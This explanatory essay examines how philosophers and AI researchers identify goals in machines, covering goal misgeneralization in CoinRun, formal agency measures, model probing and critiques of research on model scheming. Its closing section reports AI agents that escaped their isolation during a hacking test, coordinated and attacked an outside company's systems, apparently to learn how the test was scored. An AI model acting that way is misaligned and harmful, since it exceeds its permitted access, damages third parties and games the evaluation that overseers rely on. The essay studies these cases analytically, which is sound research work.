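Stout allowed that machines might be agents. He thought the neural networks of the 1980s fell short because they only reacted to past failures and didn't work out in advance what was best. He expected the gap to begin to close if engineers combined these networks with senses that actively tested hypotheses. People are also made of neurons connected to organs, and if you do the same with stainless steel, he wrote, "you have a baby teleological robot".

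### A heating agent that reads its messages

Engineers now build systems that look more like what Stout described. They train a language model, a large neural network, to predict text, and then train it further to produce outputs that people or automatic checks approve. In a language-model agent, the model's output operates tools such as a web browser or an email account, and the results return to it as text.

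If such an agent were given Stout's building to heat, it could read the sensors, run the boiler and send messages. The table compares the agent with a thermostat and a chess program. None of these writers had one in mind, so the last column gives what their views seem to imply about it.

| View | Thermostat | Chess program | Heating agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boden: a model of the goal directs behaviour | Hardly; it has only a dial setting | Yes, for chess | Yes, if it has a working model of the building |
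| Dennett: ascribing beliefs and desires helps us predict | Possible, but we gain little | Yes | Yes |
| Bennett: no simpler law unites the behaviour | No | To some degree, for chess | Yes, if its methods are varied enough |
| Taylor: the purposes are its own | No | No | No, unless things matter to it |
| Stout: it adapts to whatever is the best means | No | Arguably, for chess | Possibly |

We can give all three systems a version of Anna's test. The thermostat can go wrong, as when somebody holds a match under it, but it has only one way of picking out the temperature, so it can't respond to the temperature under one description and fail to respond under another.

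A chess program can treat the same position differently depending on the order of moves that led to it. For example, White can reach the same position by moving either the queen's pawn or the bishop's pawn first. A program that looks up its openings by move order may find a reply for one order but not the other.

The heating agent can do more than this. Suppose it has instructions never to disturb the director. It reads that a window is open in room 12 and emails whoever is there to ask them to close it. That person is the director, which the agent could not have learned from its messages. When somebody tells it, it apologises and writes to the caretaker next time. To predict both emails, we need to know how the agent had identified the person in room 12. If someone had sent it a false report, it could also ask someone to close a window that was never open.

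The replacement test can mislead us here. Suppose the agent behaves sensibly when its instructions give the temperature as 20 degrees Celsius and badly when they give it as 68 degrees Fahrenheit, although it correctly states, when asked, that the two are equal. Replacing one name for the temperature with the other changes its behaviour, but not because it doesn't know they are equal. The director's case supports an intentional description because the agent's behaviour changes sensibly once it has the missing information. Here no information is missing, and we would do better to look for a flaw in the training. People also respond to irrelevant differences in wording, so one such flaw wouldn't show that the agent has no beliefs. If most of its behaviour were like that, there would be little reason to ascribe any.

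Bennett's unity condition concerns whether some simple kind of input goes with some simple kind of output throughout the episodes in question. The agent may learn that a room is cold from a number, a complaint in Spanish or a joke about penguins, and may respond by running the boiler, ordering a part or writing to the caretaker. The texts it reads and writes in these episodes have no common shape. The same operation, predicting the next piece of text, produces everything the agent does, but it does not fail the condition for that reason, any more than a rat fails it because the same laws about nerve cells cover everything the rat does.

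Bennett also requires that the unity be more than a coincidence. For animals, he relies on evolution and learning to meet this requirement, but he mentions in passing that one form of special creation would also meet it. A chess program has a designer who chose its parts because they help it win games. A language model's training can play the same role if it kept whatever worked across many tasks. But a model may also produce the right email because its training data included thousands like it, so a fair test would use a problem that doesn't closely resemble anything in that data.

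The model's statements about itself are weaker evidence than its actions. It can write "I want everyone to be comfortable" because people write such things. Such a sentence doesn't establish a belief or a wish on its own, and neither does the "yes" in Davidson's example of a man asked about life on Mars. We also need to see whether the stated wish fits how the agent handles the boiler.

Stout's example of the open window shows how the agent differs from the old rule-based system. The old system needed a programmer to write a new rule, but the agent may need only a message about the window, much as the diabetic needs only to know about the injection. Whether the agent meets Stout's standard depends on how often information alone is enough. It is closer to the pancreas if engineers have to retrain it for each new kind of problem.

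Taylor's requirement that a person be able to reply separated people from machines much more clearly in 1985 than it does now, since language models reply to almost anything. He would presumably say that a reply must also come from a point of view, and that it makes no difference *to the agent* whether the building is warm. Nothing in the story of room 12 counts against him, because we could tell the whole story in terms of what the agent had information about and what it did, without deciding whether it cared.

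We could also tell this without deciding whether the agent is conscious. Dennett set that question aside for the chess computer. Stout allows that an agent may need the potential for consciousness, but not consciousness itself, since people remain agents while they sleep. He also accepts that very young babies are probably not yet agents on his account, although few people would doubt that a crying baby feels something. So even if we clearly showed that the heating agent acts on beliefs about the building, we would not have shown that it feels anything, and it could feel something but still judge the state of the windows badly.

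## Identifying goals in the behaviour of AI systems

A person who trains a program knows what she rewarded, but the program may have learned to do something else that earned the same reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and picks up a coin. They trained a program by reinforcement learning, which makes a program more likely to repeat choices that led to reward. The program earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

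When the experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the program usually ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. "It seeks the coin" and "it goes right" had described its behaviour equally well in every training level, just as "it goes to the same place" and "it makes the same turn" describe behaviour in a maze equally well until the experimenter changes the starting point.

The number of coins the program collects is a poor guide to which description is correct, because a player who ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the trained program got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline program got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference could come from the trained program's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the program jumped up and down indefinitely with the coin just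 to its left.

Besides "goes right", another possible explanation was that the program might have been heading for walls, since the coin had always been next to a tall one. Langosco and colleagues needed further tests to rule this out. They also found that the program learned to go for the coin much more reliably if they placed it at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that programs learned to find coins anywhere even when the coin's position in training varied only within the last fifth of the level.

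Langosco and colleagues ran another experiment that resembles the one with the dog that salivated at a red triangle. They trained a program to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, so its behaviour depended more on colour than on shape.

These tests distinguish between candidate goals, but they don't show that the program has a goal at all. A program that "goes right" could be heading for a destination by whatever route is open, or it could have a fixed tendency to press the right-hand button. Langosco and colleagues wanted to count only the first as pursuing the wrong goal, and they took their method for distinguishing the two from an earlier paper.

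### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's contrast between stances into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that takes it from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by the goal it pursues. An observer works out how probable the recorded behaviour would be if the system were a device, and how probable it would be if it were an agent. If she starts with no preference between the two, the probability that it is an agent is

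*P(agent, given the behaviour) = P(behaviour, if agent) ÷ [P(behaviour, if agent) + P(behaviour, if device)].*

In an invented example, a delivery robot turns left, right, right, left, right, right at six junctions. We consider two goals and two devices, each with a 10 per cent chance of error at every junction.

| Hypothesis | Turns it predicts | Correct | Probability of the actual turns |
|---|---|---|---|
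| Agent going to the charger | L R R L R R | 6 | 0.9⁶ = 0.531 |
| Agent going to the workshop | L R R R L L | 3 | 0.9³ × 0.1³ = 0.0007 |
| Device that always turns left | L L L L L L | 2 | 0.9² × 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 |
| Device that always turns right | R R R R R R | 4 | 0.9⁴ × 0.1² = 0.0066 |

The average is 0.266 for the two agents and 0.0033 for the two devices. The probability that the robot is an agent is therefore 0.266 ÷ (0.266 + 0.0033), or about 99 per cent.

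Now somebody suggests a third device, which turns left, then right twice, and repeats. Its pattern matches all six turns, which raises the average for devices to 0.179 and lowers the probability of an agent to 60 per cent. The robot's behaviour hasn't changed. The probability was higher before only because we hadn't thought of this device.

We can better distinguish an agent from the repeating device by moving the charger. Suppose the way there is now right, left, right, right, left, right, and the robot makes every turn correctly. The repeating device would get only two of these turns right. Given both journeys, the probability that the robot is an agent is above 99.9 per cent.

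Orseau and colleagues ran a fuller version of this calculation on a triangle moving among walls and four coloured balloons. Each of their agents had one balloon as its goal. Their devices reacted only to their last move and to whatever was directly in front of them, which still allowed about 10¹⁴ different devices. They averaged over all possible rates of slips instead of fixing one.

A triangle that ran in circles was classified as a device, as was one that followed the walls, though a person might have said that it wanted to avoid the walls. A triangle that went straight to a balloon was classified as an agent. So was one that took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, because the balloon was so hard to reach that no simple device would have got there.

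The method classified a randomly moving triangle as a device with 92 per cent probability, although neither the device description nor the agent description predicted its moves well. The method has to divide the probability between these two descriptions, so a high probability for one may only mean that the other predicted slightly worse.

The calculation works roughly like Bennett's rule, in that it counts against attributing a goal when a simple mechanism accounts for the same behaviour. But it gives a probability rather than Bennett's yes or no, and it requires the observer to list the mechanisms. Orseau and colleagues accept that this probability is subjective, since it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

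### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is well suited to stopping the water, but it isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. They use this example to argue against identifying agents only by what systems actually do.

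The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a strip of three squares and can head left or right. The floor is icy, so one time in four the mouse slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its probability of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it heads left, the probability is 0.3.

The experimenter can now change the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four. Heading left becomes the better choice, with a probability of 0.7. A mouse that learns this and starts heading left is adapting to the effects of its movements. Hershberger's chicks, which had to walk away from their food bowl to reach it, failed a very similar test.

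A further step separates ends from means. Suppose the experimenter delivers the cheese wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it had cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that repeats such interventions on every variable in a system and uses the results to identify which variables are decisions and which are goals. They prove the algorithm correct under strong assumptions, such as that agents know about the interventions and always choose the best available policy.

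Under this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the replacement, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that a program trained by reinforcement learning is usually not an agent once training has stopped, because its policy is frozen, and that the agent is instead the system that includes the training.

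By this definition, the CoinRun program would probably not count as an agent, even if it reached the right-hand end by a hundred different routes. A language model's weights are also usually frozen when people use it, but if someone tells it that the controls are reversed and it acts accordingly, it has adapted its behaviour in the relevant sense. Kenton and colleagues mention how easily people can be told of such changes. A language model can be tested in the same way, but a program that sees only the pixels of a game cannot.

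### How much a goal improves prediction

The third proposal, from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), scores behaviour against a particular goal. The goal is expressed as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The paper calls behaviour goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict the behaviour well by assuming that the system is optimising that function.

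The calculation has three steps. We first list the ways a system with this goal might behave, from hopeless to perfect, assuming nothing about it beyond how well it does. We then pick the one that best predicts the observed behaviour. Finally, we subtract the score of a random guess:

*Score = average log-probability under the best goal model − average log-probability under random choice.*

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best goal model predicts that the mouse will go towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Using natural logarithms, the model's average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random choice between the two directions gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score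 for one choice between two options.

A mouse that always moved away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one can give such cases a minus sign. They also found that perfect behaviour scores lower when the goal is easy. When they enlarged the goal area in a small simulated world, the score for reaching it dropped, because more policies would have reached it anyway.

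The score depends heavily on which outcomes we choose. In the original CoinRun levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end always went together, so a program would get the same score for both. And any program that never varies its response to a situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us little. The same problem arose with the forty trials, where a colleague could always find some class of behaviour that fitted the law. A researcher can avoid it by naming the outcome before she looks at the behaviour, and choosing one the system could fail to bring about.

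### Effort and ability in language models

All three methods have trouble with a system that tries and fails. A weak chess program may want to win as much as a strong one, if either wants anything, but its moves are harder to predict from that goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to remove the effect of ability. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as follows:

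*Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result at full ability − random result).*

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement is slightly wrong. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model could reach 17 by using all its skill at measuring, and actually reaches 16. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15), or one half. (The last two heights are invented.)

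To find out what a model could do at full ability, the researchers tested it on parts of the task separately. They asked it only to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated ten thousand towers built by someone who made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

Three other tasks worked similarly. In one, the model was given the exact height of each block and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In another, it also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all of this with the measuring.

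Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, even on tasks with five blocks or fewer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the evidence that they fell short was uncertain. Many models took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Encouraging the models in the prompt helped only somewhat. Each model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, which is some reason to think the test measures a real trait.

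The models are old by now, but using newer ones wouldn't fix a problem with the design. Someone who measures accurately and plans well may still be bad at keeping both in mind at once. Similarly, a model that does worse on the whole task than its performance on the parts predicts may lack the ability to combine skills, rather than effort. The researchers could test this by reminding the model of its measurements at every step. If it then did as well as predicted, it had probably been having trouble keeping track of them.

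The study also compared its measure with persistence. In one test, a tower fell when it reached a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. In another, the researchers counted how many times a model measured a block before it gave an answer. They warn that a language model can get stuck repeating the same output, so a high count may come from something like a habit, the same doubt that arose about a rat's five-hundredth press.

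In all these tasks the researchers told the model what goal to pursue. The results therefore show how fully a model pursues a goal it has been given, but can't show whether it has any others.

### Looking inside the model

Behaviour can also mislead when a system relies on false information to pursue a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines behavioural tests with an attempt to read a model's information from its internal activity. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that outsiders can run and inspect, had to find its way through mazes of up to 15 by 15 squares. The model received the whole maze as text and chose one step at a time.

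The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in those with more walls. Reflecting or rotating the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. If the model had merely learned to go right, as the CoinRun program did, a reflection should have ruined its performance.

When the maze had a locked door, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, it took the useless key in about two thirds of runs. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys usually help in games. Like Adams's heavily trained rats, it sometimes kept doing something that no longer helped it reach the goal.

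For the internal part, the researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. They trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from these numbers what was in each square. The probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. It usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions, but it often got the walls wrong.

The researchers then checked the model's moves against the map the probe had recovered. About 82 per cent were the best available on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 58 per cent on average were correct on the recovered map. These mistakes look like cases Bennett's repaired law was meant to cover, in which an animal does what would get it to its goal if its information were right.

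That last figure should be compared with chance, because there are only four possible moves and two of them often lead towards the goal, so some mistakes would fit a wrong map by luck. The model's moves also fitted the real maze slightly better overall than they fitted the recovered one. Arghal and colleagues think this is because the probe had to give a single position for the goal, although the model's information was vaguer. The fit improved when they allowed several positions, but having more positions also makes any move easier to fit.

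The probe may also find information that the model doesn't use. Packard and McGaugh could inactivate a rat's hippocampus and see whether the rat still went to the old place. Arghal and colleagues tried something comparable by replacing some of the model's activations with those from a maze where the goal was elsewhere. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing one layer at the points where the probe had read the map had no effect. They say that establishing a causal link remains an open problem.

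### Whether anyone can measure goals objectively

Some philosophers doubt that any of this work measures a property of the system. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask what a mouse wants when it goes for cheese. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Researchers can always specify the goal more finely, and they see no general way to say which specification is right. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

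They add several cases where the formal measures go wrong. In one, a mouse searches a maze that contains no cheese. Nothing it does affects whether it gets cheese, so MacDermott and colleagues' score is zero, the same as if it were wandering about. In another, two mice compete for one piece of cheese. Each has to guess what the other will do, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out.

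The first case resembles the alchemist's search. A definition that mentions only real outcomes, whether from 1943 or 2024, can't cover either. A researcher can still run the mouse in mazes that contain cheese, observe how it searches there, and check whether it searches the empty maze in the same way. This gives her grounds for saying what the mouse is looking for, but it doesn't give her a score for the empty maze.

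Tests can also partly answer the question of how finely to specify a goal. We can't list everything a mouse might want, but we can test one possibility by offering it mozzarella. The CoinRun experimenters found that "the coin" was the wrong description of their program's goal and that "the right-hand end" was a better one than "a wall", though they never found the one correct description. The researcher chooses which contrast to test, but anyone who repeats the test with the same program should get the same result, whatever they think about goals in general.

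Rajcic and Søgaard also object to looking for goals inside a system, because different systems may carry out the same goal in different ways. They trained up to a thousand small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is good evidence against one method of identifying goals, but the networks still differed, and testing a network on fresh examples of both tasks would have shown which one it had learned. A probe trained on one model, like the one Arghal and colleagues used, also doesn't have to work on others, just as Kim's local reductions don't have to hold for more than one species.

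Rajcic and Søgaard propose watching AI systems act together in realistic simulations, without first defining the systems' goals, and looking for features such as persistence. This would help with the two mice, but someone would still have to classify the behaviour by deciding whether a system that tries a second route is persisting with the first task or has begun another. Rajcic and Søgaard are fairly relaxed about practical uses of the existing measures, and mainly ask researchers to state their assumptions and not apply the measures too widely.

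### The charge of circularity

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, want agency to be an objective feature of a system, and they think we should not look for it in behaviour. If we infer agency only from outward behaviour, they argue, we make behaviour the criterion for agency and will call a good mimic an agent. Behaviour also depends on luck and circumstances, as when the best poker player at the table loses because of bad cards.

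They propose to look at how a system processes information, and distinguish three classes:

- A Class I system reacts to its present input and has no memory. Their examples include simple reflexes and on/off thermostats.
- A Class II system has internal states that store something of the past, but it combines them with new input by a fixed rule.
- A Class III system changes the rule itself as a result of its own activity.

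Only Class III systems can be agents, on their view, though belonging to that class isn't enough to make something an agent.

Inferring a goal from behaviour would be circular if researchers used the same behaviour to confirm the goal. Meehl's answer about reinforcers applies here too. If we infer from one set of mazes that a robot is going to its charger, and then predict its turns when the charger is somewhere new, the prediction can fail. The poker example supports this kind of test, because we would judge the player by what she does with other cards. Kagan and colleagues are right that behaviour can mislead, since two systems could behave alike in every test we run and still differ inside, but that does not make the inference circular.

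A system's class also seems to depend on how we describe it. A language model with frozen weights applies one fixed rule to a growing text, which suggests Class II. But if we tell it that the controls are reversed, it responds differently to every later instruction, and we could equally well say that its rule has changed. The same goes for a brain, whose connections change with experience according to fixed laws of chemistry. We would need a further principle to distinguish the rule from a stored state.

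### Scheming and the signing apes

Since about 2024, researchers have reported that some language models appear to scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) criticises the standard of evidence in this work and compares the research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes.

Attempts to teach chimpanzees to sign produced some famous anecdotes. One chimpanzee, Washoe, saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have signed for the water and then for the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace tried to teach another chimpanzee, Nim, and at first thought he had succeeded. When his group studied the video recordings, they found that many of Nim's signs followed prompts from his teachers and often copied them.

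Summerfield and colleagues find that work on AI scheming shares three faults with ape-language research: researchers attribute human traits too readily, rely too much on anecdotes and description, and lack a clear theory of what they are looking for. The comparison with the chimpanzee Nim is apt, because a prompt can produce the behaviour in both cases. If an experimenter tells a model to achieve its goal at all costs and it then deceives someone, it may be following the instruction as it understood it. To find out, the experimenter needs to run the same scenario without those words.

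This criticism is about methods, and it leaves open whether any model schemes. Unlike Terrace, AI researchers can run the same model a thousand times from the same starting point, change one sentence, and measure how its behaviour changes. A company might reasonably take precautions on weaker evidence than a scientist would want, since missing a real case could do serious harm, but the need for precautions doesn't make the evidence stronger.

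### The motive for an attack

The question of motive became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

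This sorts the agents' acts by their end. Copying a file could belong to either project, and the log would look the same in both cases. What the agents did next could help to decide between them, as could what they wrote to each other while working. A burglar who walks past the jewellery to photograph the alarm, for example, is probably not after the jewellery. The agents' messages are better evidence than answers given later to an investigator, because other agents acted on them. They are still text from a language model, though, and need to fit what the agents did.

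There is also a third possibility, that the agents wanted a high score and looked into the scoring as a means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that when a system can affect an outcome only through some intermediate step, it will appear at least as directed towards the step as towards the outcome. A measure based on prediction alone could therefore mistake a means for an end. Kenton and colleagues' method of cutting the link between them is more promising. In a sealed copy of the test, with no outside system within reach, the experimenters could change what the agents have to gain:

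| Change to the test | Agents want to understand the scoring | Agents want the answers | Agents want a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the scoring fully beforehand | Stop investigating it | Still look for the answers | Use the explanation, and look further if it isn't enough |
| Supply the answers | Still investigate the scoring | Stop looking | Use the answers and probably stop |
| Convince them that nobody will score the run | Still investigate the scoring | Still look for the answers | Lose their reason for doing either |

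These predictions assume that the agents believe what the experimenters tell them, which would need to be checked separately. Different agents might also fall into different columns.

Without such tests, the sorting of messages has to meet the four conditions on a testable classification. Investigators could write down beforehand what counts as a sign of each motive, and have two people sort the same messages separately without knowing which motive the investigators suspect. They should also check how many of the messages are independent. The agents were reading one another's messages, so if one wrote that it was studying the scoring and several hundred repeated this, the investigators may have only one independent statement of that motive.
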